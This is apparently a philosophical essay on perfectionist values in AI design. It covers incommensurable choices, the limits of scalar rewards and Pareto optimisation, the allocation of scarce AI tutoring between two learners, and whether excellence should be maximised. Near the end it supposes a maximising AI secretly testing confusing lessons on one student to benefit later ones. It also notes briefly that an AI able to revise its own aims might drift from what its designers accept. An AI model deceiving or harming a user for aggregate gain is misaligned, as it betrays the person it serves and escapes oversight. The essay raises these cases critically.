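For Daniel, the improvement might be a slightly higher salary from the orchestra. If he was undecided because the two lives were exactly equal, the extra money should lead him to choose the orchestra. If he is still undecided, they weren't equal. Chang cites empirical work suggesting that people do make judgements of this kind.

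John Finnis, whose list of basic goods includes friendship and aesthetic experience, explains incommensurability by saying that each option has some appeal that the other lacks. Friendship and music give Daniel different things, so more of one doesn't replace the other. This is only part of the explanation, because apple pie also has an appeal that a lifetime's achievement lacks, and Chang points out that the achievement is clearly better. James Griffin adds that people can feel an irreplaceable loss even when they know which option is best. Someone who prefers vanilla ice cream may choose two scoops of it over one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate. So Daniel's regret at leaving his friends wouldn't show that his options were incommensurable.

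Raz has a further argument about relationships. Suppose someone offers you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. But if Raz is right, and the point extends to friendship, an AI that told Daniel how many concerts a friend is worth would encourage an attitude that makes him a worse friend.

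### Ignorance, missing units and parity

Daniel also doesn't know whether he would enjoy touring or whether his friends will stay in town, and an AI could help him with both. Chang argues that some choices would remain hard even with full information. For example, you might taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, when all that matters is which tastes better to you now, and find neither tastier than the other. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but you still don't find it tastier than the sorbet. It is hard to see what information you could be missing.

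Careers differ from desserts because people have no special authority over how good a career would be for them. Chang replies that a person can still be practically certain that neither career is better, just as they can be certain enough that they turned off the kitchen lights not to go back and check. Chang grants that this certainty is harder to reach when more is at stake, so the argument is weaker for Daniel's career than for his dessert.

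Chang uses "incommensurable" more broadly than Raz, for any values that have no common unit of measurement. For example, nobody can say that a philosopher's intellectual satisfaction is 1.18 times as great as a lawyer's financial security. But options without a common unit can still have a clear ranking, as the pie and the lifetime's achievement do, so the lack of one doesn't make a choice hard. The trouble for AI comes from incommensurability in Raz's stricter sense, in which neither option is better and they are not equal.

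On Chang's account, options like Daniel's are *on a par*, which is a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Chang thinks people overlook parity because they expect values to behave like weights, where one thing must be heavier than another, lighter or the same. She distinguishes the size of a difference in value from whether it favours one option. If the orchestra is better, the difference has some size and favours the orchestra. If the two lives are equal, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference has some size but favours neither. Options tend to be on a par when they are roughly as good as each other overall but good in very different ways.

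To show that options on a par are still comparable, Chang compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the one before and the last is plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is therefore comparable with the last sculptor. Chang thinks that one small step along the series can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. The premise about small steps looks weak, since similar reasoning would prove that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains one removes.

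Epistemicists such as Paul Forrester reject incommensurability. They hold that one of Daniel's lives is better, or that the two are exactly equal, but that he can't tell which. On their view, his indifference to the higher salary shows only that his judgement is too coarse to register a small difference. John Broome and others think instead that "better than" is vague. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, it may be neither true nor false that the orchestra is the better life.

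If the epistemicists are right, Daniel's question has an answer, and a sufficiently capable AI might find it and would have reason to tell him. Chang holds that there is no answer. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls epistemicism a minority position and thinks that most philosophers in the field regard such choices as hard in themselves. That doesn't refute epistemicism, but a developer who wrongly assumes that there is always an answer will steer people for no good reason. Wrongly assuming that some choices have no answer seems less serious, because the developer will only withhold some advice, at least until someone shows how an AI could discover the hidden ranking.

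### What a weighted sum does

Many AI training methods need a *scalar reward*, a single number for each outcome that is used to rank them all. When designers care about several objectives, they often multiply each one by a weight and add up the results. Suppose an AI gives each of Daniel's possible lives one score out of ten for music and another for friendship.

| | Music | Friendship | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
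|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life A (orchestra) | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Life A, slightly improved | 8.2 | 3 | 5.6 | 6.12 |
| Life B (teaching) | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

With equal weights, the two lives tie. If the orchestra hires a better conductor and the music score rises to 8.2, life A scores 5.6 and the other life 5.5. An AI that maximises this reward would then recommend the orchestra every time, though Daniel may know about the conductor and still find neither life better. A weighted sum can represent one life as better than, worse than or equal to another, but it cannot represent a case where none of these is true.

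The weights matter more than the conductor. If music has weight w and friendship has weight 1 − w, life A scores 3 + 5w and life B scores 7 − 3w, so A scores higher whenever w is above 0.5. At 0.6, A scores 6.0 and B scores 5.2, while at 0.4, A scores 5.0 and B scores 5.8. A careers adviser slightly biased towards music affects perhaps a few hundred people, many of whom will hear the opposite from someone else, but an AI designer who sets w at 0.6 could push every user in Daniel's position towards the orchestra.

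If the lives are incommensurable, nobody in this crowd ends up with a worse life than he would otherwise have had, but there can still be a loss. In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) mentions the view that a society does best when its members achieve excellence in a wide variety of domains, which may be part of what people admire about ancient Greece. On that view, a perfectionist has reason to object to an AI that steers everyone toward the same kind of life, even if each person does well.

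Equal weights aren't neutral either. Hurka points out that any ratio between two goods depends on the units used to measure them. Suppose one unit of knowledge is worth two units of achievement, which makes knowledge look like the greater good. If we make the unit of knowledge a quarter of the size, it is worth only half a unit of achievement, and achievement looks greater. If the AI marked Daniel's music out of twenty and his friendships out of ten, equal weights would favour the orchestra by 9.5 to 7.5. Hurka thinks we can still say informally that one good is greater if most people should spend most of their time on it. But a designer would have to make that judgement about how people should live before choosing the weights.

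One way to avoid exchange rates is to rank the goods themselves, so that any amount of friendship is better than any amount of music. Hurka finds such claims hard to accept, because if virtue had this priority over pleasure, a virtuous life of constant agony would be better than a slightly less virtuous life of ecstasy.

Even within one good, a single formula can steer people toward one kind of life. In his 2011 book *The Best Things in Life*, Hurka values knowledge partly by how much it explains. If four facts are worth one unit each, a truth that explains all four is worth five units, one for itself and four for the facts below it. In a review of the book, Kraut objects that this makes theoretical physics the best intellectual life for nearly everyone. A biographer of Hitler would do badly, because her subject has few general laws. Hurka didn't intend this, and he says in the book that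 no one type of life is best for all. But an AI that maximised the formula would still recommend physics to nearly everyone.

Developers could try to learn the weights from people's choices instead of setting them by hand. But the model of choice that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, in which the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its utility, can fail to fit those choices. Suppose people choose A over B half the time, and choose A+ over A 95% of the time. The even split means that A and B have the same utility, so the model predicts that people will also choose A+ over B 95% of the time. If they instead split evenly between A+ and B, no set of utilities fits all three results. Training will still produce utilities, but they will misdescribe at least one of the comparisons.

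Wang calls a related difficulty the *unreliability problem*. If Daniel joins the orchestra, he may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking about what sort of person he wants to be. The record of his choice is the same in each case, so an AI trained on such records can't reliably learn what he values.

### Hurka on well-rounded lives

Perfectionists have a better way to weigh goods than fixed weights. In *The Well-Rounded Life*, Hurka (1987) uses the indifference graph from economics, on which each line joins equally good combinations of two goods. With fixed weights the lines are straight, because a unit of friendship is always worth the same amount of music. Hurka thinks a good can count for more when someone has less of it relative to other goods, which makes the lines curve.

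One simple formula with this feature multiplies the two scores, though Hurka isn't committed to it. Life A then gets 24 and life B gets 28, so Daniel should stay and teach. The formula also gives sensible advice about what to do next. In life A, an extra point of friendship would add 8 to the result and an extra point of music only 3, so an AI using the formula would tell Daniel to phone his friends. In life B, an extra point of friendship would add 4 and an extra point of music 7, so the AI would tell him to practise.

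Hammerton explains in *Well-Being and Meaning in Life* that, on this view, balance can make up for a smaller total. A life with five units of each of two goods may be better than a life with three of one and eight of the other, even though its total is ten rather than eleven. It is much more controversial to prefer five and five to five and ten, since the second life has more of one good and no less of the other. Multiplying the two amounts ranks the balanced life higher in the first case, by 25 to 24, but lower in the second, by 25 to 50.

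One objection is that this favours dabblers. Hurka replies, partly on empirical grounds, that people who spread themselves across many goods can end up mediocre in all of them, though different pursuits can also help one another. He concludes that the best life for most people involves moderate specialisation in one or a few goods.

Darwin's life shows how reasonable people can disagree about such choices. Late in life he found that scientific work had dulled his imagination and his feeling for literature. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall thought nobody could wish that Darwin had spent one of his three working hours a day on politics or philanthropy, or had left the origin of species undiscovered so that he could go on enjoying Wordsworth. Darwin reportedly told one of his daughters that if he had his life again he would read a few lines of poetry every day. Hammerton thinks both were right.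 Rashdall was judging how meaningful the life was, which depends on the amount of good in it, and Darwin was judging how good it was for him, which also depends on balance. An AI advising a young Darwin would need to know which of the two it was meant to promote, though it might also notice that reading a few lines of poetry a day would barely have slowed his scientific work.

Hurka's method improves on fixed weights, but it doesn't solve the problem of incommensurable options, because its curved lines still rank every option against every other. If Daniel's music score in the orchestra rose to 9.4, life A would score 28.2 against 28 and the AI would reverse its advice. Chang lists Hurka's 1993 book among works that allow comparisons of value to be imprecise, so Hurka probably wouldn't want an AI to treat that difference as decisive. Hurka also says that the opposite ideal, concentrating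 on one good to achieve as much of it as possible, is at least initially plausible. A designer who chooses a formula for balance is therefore taking sides between two views of how to live.

### Why optimisers miss hard choices

Wang argues that the problem is optimisation itself. Designers who want an AI to pursue several objectives have two basic methods. One is the weighted sum, which assumes completeness and so can never classify two options as incommensurable. The other is *Pareto optimisation*, which discards any option that does worse than another on some objective and better on none. For instance, it would discard a version of Daniel's teaching life with a friendship score of 6, and keep lives A and B.

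Pareto optimisation looks promising because it doesn't force a choice between the lives it keeps. Wang describes a study of American liver transplants that used it well. Sharing organs over longer distances gives the sickest patients fairer access, but it costs more and keeps each liver on ice for longer. Researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies, identified those that could not improve on one outcome without doing worse on another, and left the choice among them to policymakers.

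But we learn little about how two options compare from knowing that both survive this process. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both Pareto optimal if the objectives include cake, though the choice between them is easy. Equally good options survive too. One shopper may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, while another finds the two bundles incommensurable. Both would get the same list of surviving options. A designer who then uses a weighted sum to choose from the list is assuming completeness again. AI agents that work by optimisation can't tell incommensurable options from equal ones, or from options with a clear ranking, which Wang calls the *identification problem*.

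Values that cannot be ranked would be a problem for alignment even if everyone agreed on them. A group of experts might be certain that efficiency and fairness both matter, and just as certain that no precise ratio between them is correct. An AI that weighed them by a precise ratio would then be misaligned with all of the experts. Wang thinks this problem also affects Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal to align AI with the standards of a social role, since the standards for a good assistant can conflict in the same way.

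Wang also argues that people will distrust an AI that never finds a choice hard. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote about a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. If the student had found this easy, we would think something was wrong with him. This argument is weaker because, as Wang concedes, people have long let ordinary software make decisions without expecting it to find them hard.

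Daniel's assistant would probably be a language model, which can tell him that his choice is hard and explain why. Wang doesn't think this solves the identification problem. On Wang's view, the model is predicting text in the role of someone who makes decisions, not weighing objectives of its own. Wang accepts that the argument about optimisers therefore doesn't apply directly to language models, but denies that their answers show any grasp of incommensurability. Economists' studies of how these models choose can't detect it, because they assume that the model either prefers one option or is indifferent. A model's uncertainty about its next word isn't good evidence of it either, since that uncertainty could equally come from ignorance or a tie. Developers could train a model on examples that people had labelled as incommensurable, but few people distinguish incommensurability from indifference,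 and the experts who do would be unrepresentative.

Some of this is too pessimistic about advice. If a model reliably told Daniel that neither life was better when that was true, it would hardly matter to him whether the model was weighing anything. The small-improvement test can also largely separate incommensurability from equality, though Wang says behaviour alone can't. The statistician Leonard Savage used a version of the test in 1954 to tell preference from indifference. A developer could describe Daniel's options to a model many times, improve one of them slightly, and see whether the recommendation changes. Wang is right that this wouldn't distinguish incommensurability from ignorance.

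Wang sketches a possible solution, based on an idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. They suggest that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. An AI could therefore contain several reward models with slightly different weights, and recommend an option only if all of them scored it highest. Suppose one model gives music a weight of 0.45 and the other 0.55. The first scores teaching at 5.65 and the orchestra at 5.25, while the second scores teaching at 5.35 and the orchestra at 5.75, so the AI classifies the choice as hard. The choice remains hard if the orchestra's music score rises to 8.2, as the small-improvement test requires. If it rises to 9, both models score the orchestra higher.

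Wang hasn't tested the idea and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single reward. The designer also has to decide which weights are permissible. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, even the maximum music score of ten would not produce agreement on the orchestra. But the idea still seems an improvement, because the designer's choice now mainly affects how often the AI makes a recommendation rather than which life it pushes everyone towards.

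### Returning the choice to the person

Chang proposes in *Human in the Loop!* that machines should recognise hard choices and never settle them by tossing a coin. In a line that Wang quotes, a machine that meets one should "halt its processing and await human input". Goodman (2021) similarly argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that a single scalar objective can't represent parity, and that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices.

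Chang involves a person because people can do more than pick. When the facts don't favour either option, someone can *commit* to one and so create a new reason for choosing it. If Daniel commits himself to music, he may then have most reason to join the orchestra, while another cellist with the same offer may commit himself to his friends and have most reason to stay. Daniel could also drift into the orchestra because it will please his parents. Chang doesn't think drifting is irrational, but Daniel would not have made the choice his own as he would by committing to it.

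Raz thinks that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, simply wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it. Chang objects that either the want was relevant from the start, in which case Raz has counted it twice, or it wasn't, in which case he has changed the question. Ana, for example, has wanted to run her uncle's hotel since childhood. If an AI included this wish when it compared the hotel with mathematics, it shouldn't use the wish again to choose between them. Wall and Sobel (2025) describe "hybrid goods", whose value comes partly from objective features and partly from a person's own liking for them. If the hotel is a good of this kind, Ana's wish belongs in the comparison itself.

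Chang is now trying to build systems that work this way. According to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, her project is developing recruitment software that refers hard choices to the hiring committee, whose members then clarify what they value and help shape the algorithm. Her team is also working on an app that would tell people whether a personal choice is hard, take them through the values at stake, and ask what they might commit to. This is so far a one-year project with simplified models, and it is too early to say how well such a system would identify hard choices in practice.

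Wang has several criticisms of Chang's proposal. Chang doesn't say which kinds of AI it concerns, and Goodman, who wrote before ChatGPT, doesn't discuss language models. Chang also assumes that an AI which chooses for us must recognise hard choices as we do, though nobody asked this of earlier software. She defines hard choices in terms of reasons, and Wang doubts that any current AI responds to reasons. Waiting for a person to decide also often defeats the purpose of automation. A self-driving car may face many hard trade-offs between one person's risk and another's, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous.

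The objection about speed is right for cars, but it hardly weakens the proposal for someone like Daniel, who has weeks to decide and is already in the conversation. The frequency of hard choices is a bigger problem. Chang thinks that even choosing a hairstyle or a toaster can be a hard choice, and few people would keep an assistant that asked them to commit themselves over such small decisions. Wang sees nothing wrong with picking arbitrarily when little is at stake, such as between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, and an assistant could reasonably do the same.

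Wang's *resolution problem* is that an AI that identifies a hard choice still can't resolve it as a person can. Wang defines resolving a hard choice as deliberating until you go from having no preference to having one, which people do by reconsidering what they want. No known technology lets an AI revise its objectives with comparable independence. Wang is unsure whether anyone should try to build such technology, since an AI that can revise its aims may do so in ways its designers would not accept. Without it, an AI that has to act alone can only pick arbitrarily. The problem hardly matters for Daniel's assistant, because the preferences that need to develop are Daniel's.

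An assistant that leaves every choice to Daniel may still serve him badly over time. The economist Amartya Sen holds that a choice is justified as long as the option isn't worse than the alternatives. Suppose Daniel leaves the orchestra for a slightly worse version of the teaching life, with a friendship score of 6.8, and a year later leaves that for a slightly worse orchestra, with a music score of 7.8. If the lives are incommensurable, neither move was to a worse life, but he is now worse off than when he started. Broome thinks this isn't irrational if Daniel has repudiated his earlier choice, and Chang thinks a commitment would have given him a reason to stay. An assistant that considered each move separately would have no grounds to object. It would need to remember his earlier choices and point out that the two moves together would leave him worse off.

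The clause could therefore become:

> Help each person develop and exercise their valuable capacities, and enjoy goods such as knowledge, friendship and freedom from pain, to a high degree. When neither of two worthwhile options is better, explain how they differ and leave the choice to the person.

The new sentence applies only within one person's life, so an AI can't use it to judge whether Daniel's music matters more than a beginner's. It also isn't a principle of political neutrality, since the AI leaves the choice to Daniel only when neither option is better. The main difficulty is that someone has to decide how readily the AI should conclude that neither is better. If it does so too readily, it will withhold useful advice, and might tell a gifted student that dropping out is simply a different kind of life. It will go back to steering people if it reaches that conclusion too rarely.

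The sentence also assumes a person who can choose. Ruth, who doesn't speak or make plans, can't commit herself to music over company, so her carers have to decide how to divide her afternoons. An AI could tell them that neither plan is better and help them notice which one she seems to enjoy, but the carers would still be the ones making the commitment.

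## Dividing help between people

The clause is about "each person", but sometimes there isn't enough help for everyone. Suppose a town pays for enough computing power for an AI tutor to give 100 hours of mathematics lessons, and two people apply. Ana wants to prepare for research. Ben left school early and is starting again with fractions. On an imaginary scale of mathematical ability, Ana is at 80 and gains 0.5 points per hour, while Ben is at 20 and gains 0.6.

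The units are invented, and probably no real scale could replace them. But they help show that perfectionists who agree on all the facts about Ana and Ben can still disagree about who should get the hours.

### Four rules for adding up excellence

| | Every hour to Ana | Every hour to Ben | Fifty hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's final level | 130 | 80 | 105 |
| Ben's final level | 20 | 80 | 50 |
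| Simple sum | 150 | 160 | 155 |
| Sum of squares | 17,300 | 12,800 | 13,525 |
| Best life | 130 | 80 | 105 |

The simplest rule is to add up everyone's levels and aim for the largest total. Ben then gets every hour because he gains more from each one, which makes the total 160, compared with 150 if Ana got them all. His lower starting level makes no difference, since a rise from 20 to 21 counts as much as a rise from 80 to 81. This is impartial, but it doesn't guarantee Ben anything. If Ana learned a little faster and gained 0.7 an hour, she would get all the hours and he would stay at 20.

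Top-weighted perfectionists give more weight to a gain the higher the person's level already is. One way to do this is to square each level before adding. Ana's rise from 80 to 81 then adds 161 to the total and Ben's rise from 20 to 21 adds only 41, so Ana gets every hour. A small change in the weighting can change who gets the hours. If the AI raised each level to the power 1.2 instead of 2, Ben would still get every hour, but at 1.25 Ana would get them all. The AI would never recommend splitting the hours, because each hour it gives to one person makes that person's next hour count for more.

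The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view "prioritarian", but philosophers normally use that word for the opposite view, that a gain matters more the worse off a person is. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gives a well-known example of that opposite view. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability, and can move either to a city where the second child could get treatment or to a suburb where the first would thrive. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the second child, even if the first would gain more, though other considerations might outweigh this. An AI that reasoned like this could add up square roots instead of squares. Ben would then get every hour, because that gives the higher total, 17.9 against 15.9.

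The rule associated with Nietzsche counts only the best life. Ana gets every hour because she could reach 130, while Ben could reach only 80. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, quotes Nietzsche as saying that people give their lives the highest value by living for "the rarest and most valuable specimens". In *Nietzsche como um filósofo perfeccionista* (2022), the Portuguese translation of a 2007 essay, Hurka calls the view "maximax" because it tells everyone to maximise the highest level that anyone reaches. Rutherford (2017), in *Nietzsche as perfectionist*, disputes on textual grounds that Nietzsche set everyone this goal.

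Whether or not Nietzsche held it, the rule would give an AI no reason to teach Ana or Ben if a mathematician somewhere is already at 150, because nothing it does for either of them will raise the highest level. Hurka also mentions Nietzsche's belief that the people with the greatest potential are the least likely to fulfil it, because they need more complicated conditions. If that is true, an AI aiming to produce a few great individuals would have to help many people who never became great, so it might teach quite widely.

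A threshold rule gives priority to bringing everyone up to a decent level. If that level is 50, Ben needs another 30 points, so he gets the first 50 hours. Harry Frankfurt defends a rule of this kind for money in *On Inequality*, arguing that it matters morally that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same. The threshold doesn't settle who gets the other 50 hours. The AI would give them to Ben if it used a simple sum, and to Ana if it added squares.

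Thresholds can also divide help badly. If Ben gained only 0.01 points an hour, a strict threshold rule would still give him all 100 hours, though he would gain only one point in total. An AI that counted how many people were above 50 would give Ben nothing, because he couldn't reach 50 in the time available, and would prefer to help someone at 49. A fixed level of ability would also be the wrong standard for Ruth, who doesn't speak or make plans.

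### Whether anyone could measure it

Adding Ana's gains to Ben's requires a scale on which a point means the same for both. If the scale's designers had placed the advanced levels slightly further apart, so that Ana gained 0.7 points an hour, the AI would give her every hour, even though she would learn exactly the same mathematics.

Squaring also requires a meaningful zero. If we add 300 to every level, Ana starts at 380 and Ben at 320. Nothing about either of them has changed, but Ben now gets every hour, because the squares add up to 288,800 if he gets them all and 287,300 if Ana does. A developer would therefore have to know what having no mathematical ability means and how far above that Ben is.

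Rawls describes similar problems with measuring happiness. One method scores each person from zero in her worst possible situation to one in her best. This favours people with simple desires, because they can get close to their maximum with very little. A perfectionist version would measure how much of their own potential people have fulfilled. If Ana could reach 200 and Ben could reach 80, then 100 hours would move Ana a quarter of the way up her scale and Ben three quarters of the way up his. Strangely, lowering the estimate of Ben's potential would strengthen his claim to help. Rawls concludes that choosing between such measures is a moral question, and this seems at least as true of measures of excellence.

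Excellence can still be judged. Rawls says that one person's work is often unquestionably better than another's. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, agrees with Chang that we can compare people across fields without a scale. On his view, even someone who knew all the facts about Bach and Einstein couldn't say that one was the greater genius by some exact amount.

Ana and Ben are both studying mathematics, so their case is easier than most. A good teacher might judge that Ben will learn to manage his own accounts while Ana will learn one more branch of topology, and could compare these gains without a numerical scale. A threshold rule may need only this kind of judgement, because it depends on whether Ben can do the things he needs mathematics for. The sums require much more precision than anyone can supply, the weighted sum most of all.

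### Rawls and Nagel on favouring the talented

Rawls distinguishes strict from moderate perfectionism. Strict perfectionists want society to arrange its institutions, and people's duties, to achieve as much excellence as possible in art, science and culture. Moderate perfectionists treat excellence as one consideration among several, and how moderate they are depends on how much weight they give it. Someone who thinks the achievements of the Greeks justified slavery gives it enormous weight, far more than someone who wants to reserve some public money for culture once everyone's basic needs are met.

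Rawls objects that strict perfectionism provides no secure basis for equal rights. If the aim is the greatest total, an equal distribution is best only under special assumptions, such as that extra help for talented people brings diminishing returns. Rawls sees little reason to expect this, and the returns may stay constant or even grow. If Ana's gains rose steadily from 0.5 in her first hour to 0.9 in her last, she would gain 70 points, and even a simple sum would favour her, by 170 to 160. The greatest total might then require very unequal rights and opportunities, and a strict perfectionist couldn't call that unjust.

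This objection is powerful for basic liberties, Rawls's main concern. It is weaker for tutoring, since Ben loses much less by being refused a tutor than by being refused a vote. Still, if many people came to depend on AI for their education, an AI that taught only the talented would determine who had real opportunities. Rawls admits that moderate perfectionism is much harder to argue against. His other main objection to it, that people disagree about what is excellent, concerns who should decide, not who should get help.

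Rawls thinks people have equal claims, however much they achieve, because they are moral persons, with aims of their own and a capacity for a sense of justice. He doesn't say that their achievements are equally good. His view protects Ben's claim to help, but Ruth may not fit this description of a moral person.

Nagel, who thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, takes a different view of culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1991 argument that a society should try to create and preserve the best things it can, and that this is just as important as spreading what is "merely good enough". He thinks this requires making use of natural inequalities, encouraging specialisation, and accepting that some people will accomplish much more than others. Nagel concludes that an egalitarian theory must be wrong if it would let haute cuisine, haute couture and beautiful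 houses die out because only some people can have them. The encyclopedia takes him to accept top-weighting.

He also cares about people like Ben, since he wants a high social minimum for everyone. He thinks reasonable people could agree to public support for excellence without agreeing about what is excellent, because they can all accept that some things are good in themselves. But in practice, taxpayers have to pay for particular operas and laboratories, which some of them will think are worthless.

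Nagel's argument seems stronger for science than for haute couture. If Ana proves a useful theorem, even people who never had a tutor can benefit from it, whereas a beautiful house mainly benefits whoever lives there. But if only the theorem matters, the AI could spend the 100 hours looking for a proof itself.

### Parfit and the best things in life

Population ethics gives perfectionists another reason to give extra weight to the best things. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) compares world A, where ten billion people have excellent lives, with world Z, where vastly more people have lives that are barely worth living. The people in Z never suffer, but all they have is muzak and potatoes. If we add up whatever makes life worth living, Z is better than A as long as its population is large enough, just as enough bottles with one drop of milk in each can hold more than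 a few full ones. Parfit calls this the *Repugnant Conclusion*.

It is hard to avoid, because a series of changes that each look like an improvement can lead to Z. In some of these changes, the people who are best off lose a little, while an equally large group who are much worse off gain a lot more. Parfit suggests looking at what is lost along the way. Suppose one step destroys Mozart's music, the next destroys Haydn's, and later steps destroy Venice and Verona. A perfectionist could say that a change is for the worse if it destroys one of "the best things in life", even if it brings people a great net benefit. These are the best creative activity, aesthetic experience and relationships, and whatever else does most to make life worth living. The perfectionist has to object early in the series, because near the end the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, and it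 would be absurd to sacrifice much for that.

Parfit distinguishes this from elitism, the view that how well the best-off people are doing matters most. He wants Mozart's music to survive, whoever gets to hear it. His argument therefore gives Ana less support than it may seem to, because mathematics won't disappear if Ben gets the tutor.

The argument also fails if the best things are worth only some finite number of times more than lesser ones. Suppose each life in A is at level 100 and each life in Z is at level 1. If we add up the levels, Z is better once it has more than a trillion people. If we square the levels first, each life in A counts for 10,000, and Z needs more than 100 trillion people. Any finite multiplier increases the population that Z needs, but a large enough Z is still better than A.

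Perfectionists can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only by giving the best things absolute priority, so that no quantity of lesser things could make up for losing them. But this is hard to believe too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that seeing a Picasso might be better than seeing a Braque, but not infinitely better. Parfit saw that music gets worse by small steps from Mozart down to muzak, so there is no obvious place for infinite superiority to begin. He also thought it would be wrong to rank preventing great suffering wholly below preserving great art, and he admitted that the perfectionist view sometimes seemed "crazy" to him.

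Thirty years later, Parfit defended a version of it that relies on imprecision. When one world has slightly better lives and another has many more people, the two may be incommensurable, like Daniel's two lives. Many small steps of this kind can lead to a world that is clearly worse, much as Daniel's two moves could leave him worse off. Parfit concedes that calling some of these steps incommensurable seems implausible, but he finds the Repugnant Conclusion harder to believe.

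Parfit also points out that real numbers can't represent such a view. If every drab life adds the same amount of value, enough of them will exceed any total. An AI trained on a scalar reward could therefore only approximate the view, for example by counting each additional drab life for less than the one before. Parfit rejects that approach because it would be monstrous to count each additional life full of suffering for less, and he sees no good reason to treat good lives differently.

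There is also a version of Z that perfectionism doesn't address. Parfit mentions a "roller-coaster" world in which people have all the good things that people in A have, but also so much that is bad that their lives are barely worth living. Great art and deep friendship still exist in this world, so a perfectionist can't object that they have vanished, and any objection has to be about the suffering.

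### Perfectionism with more equality

Some perfectionists have been egalitarians. Spinoza thought that the most important goods, such as understanding, are not competitive. When Ben understands fractions, Ana doesn't understand any less, and she may learn something by explaining them to him. This argument is more convincing for AI than for human tutors, because copies of one system can teach many people at once. But computing power is competitive, and the town has run short of it.

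In ordinary use, an assistant can help Ana without turning Ben away. The conflict arises mostly in earlier decisions by companies and public bodies, such as how much free use to allow, which languages to support, and whether to make a system better at research mathematics or at teaching beginners. Spinoza's reply will be stronger where computing is cheap, but developers will still have to choose what to work on first.

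T. H. Green thought that inequality holds back the rich as well as the poor, because people can develop fully only in a society whose members are roughly equal in power and status. This is plausible for friendship and political life, but less so for mathematics, which has flourished in some very unequal societies. Green could answer that mathematicians in those societies lacked other important excellences. That may be true, but the town still wouldn't know whether Ana would do better mathematics if Ben had the tutor.

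Hurka gives a reason to be wary of replies like these. He thinks moral philosophers are often tempted to make optimistic assumptions about the world so that they never have to choose between rival answers, and he admires Nietzsche for refusing to do this. Spinoza and Green may be right about many goods, but an AI still needs a rule for the cases where they are wrong. Perfectionists who reject top-weighting face the same problem. They expect the largest simple sum to come from a fairly equal distribution, but it won't if Ana's gains keep growing.

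A more dependable option is to limit perfectionism with a separate principle of justice. Rawls would let citizens who value opera or science agree to pay for them together, but he would not let the state tax other people for them merely because they are valuable in themselves. Public funding would have to help secure equal liberties and serve the long-term interests of the least advantaged. Under this limit, Ana's friends could buy tutoring for her, and the town could pay for it if she would later teach people like Ben.

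Perfectionists can accept such a limit without changing their minds about excellence. Parfit imagines one world with a small group at well-being level 200 and a million times as many people at level 1, and another in which the same total number of people are all at level 2. The second has nearly twice as much well-being, shared equally, but no art, science or deep friendship. Parfit thinks the first world is better, but leaves open whether we ought to choose it, because it has less total well-being, shared less equally. A developer could likewise believe that Ana's excellence would make the world better and still deny that the AI should use Ben's hours to achieve it.

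The clause would then need a third sentence:

> Help each person develop and exercise their valuable capacities, and enjoy goods such as knowledge, friendship and freedom from pain, to a high degree. When neither of two worthwhile options is better, explain how they differ and leave the choice to the person. When help is scarce, give everyone a fair share, with priority to people below a decent level, even if others could achieve more.

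For Ana and Ben, this might mean 50 hours each, which brings Ben to the threshold. The total is 155, only five points below the maximum, but Ana finishes 25 points below the level she could have reached. If some mathematics requires a level of 130, she won't be able to do it.

The more people who need help, the less time is left for Ana. If two people were in Ben's position, bringing them both to 50 would take all 100 hours and leave none for her. Dividing the hours equally among the three would bring Ana to about 97 but leave each of the others at 40, below the threshold. So the developer also has to decide whether the fair share or the priority comes first, and no theory of excellence determines which.

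## Deciding whether excellence should be maximised

The clause now gives Ana and Ben fair shares of help, but it doesn't specify how hard the AI should push either of them. Suppose Ana has chosen mathematics after all and become good at it. At six o'clock she wants to stop work and see her friends, though she could still learn something that evening. The clause's phrase "to a high degree" doesn't settle whether the AI should let her.

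### Four forms of the clause

A perfectionist could write the clause in four ways:

- bring about as much excellence as possible;
- bring about as much as possible, but let people stop at enough;
- promote excellence, but only within duties to respect people;
- treat excellence as one value among several.

Hurka's 1993 principle requires maximising excellence. It is attractive mainly because any stopping point looks arbitrary. If Ana's last theorem was good, it is hard to see why her next one wouldn't be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, maximising suits human-nature perfectionism especially well, because someone with extraordinary potential who settles for modest development has not perfected herself. But Hurka's principle is very demanding. Ana would have to care about strangers' development as much as her own, and she could never take an evening off merely because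 she had done enough.

A maximising AI might also sacrifice some people for others. Suppose it could improve its teaching by trying out deliberately confusing lessons on Ben without telling him. If Ben lost ten points and a thousand later students gained one point each, the AI would do it.

The principle is easier to live with if it permits people to stop. Philosophers call this permission an agent-centred prerogative, and it can also let people favour their own development over other people's. It fits objective-goods perfectionism better, since a successful life may need only a certain amount of friendship, knowledge and beauty. However, it doesn't help Ben, and the encyclopedia points out that it may even make things worse, because people who are free to favour their own perfection seem free to harm others for its sake.

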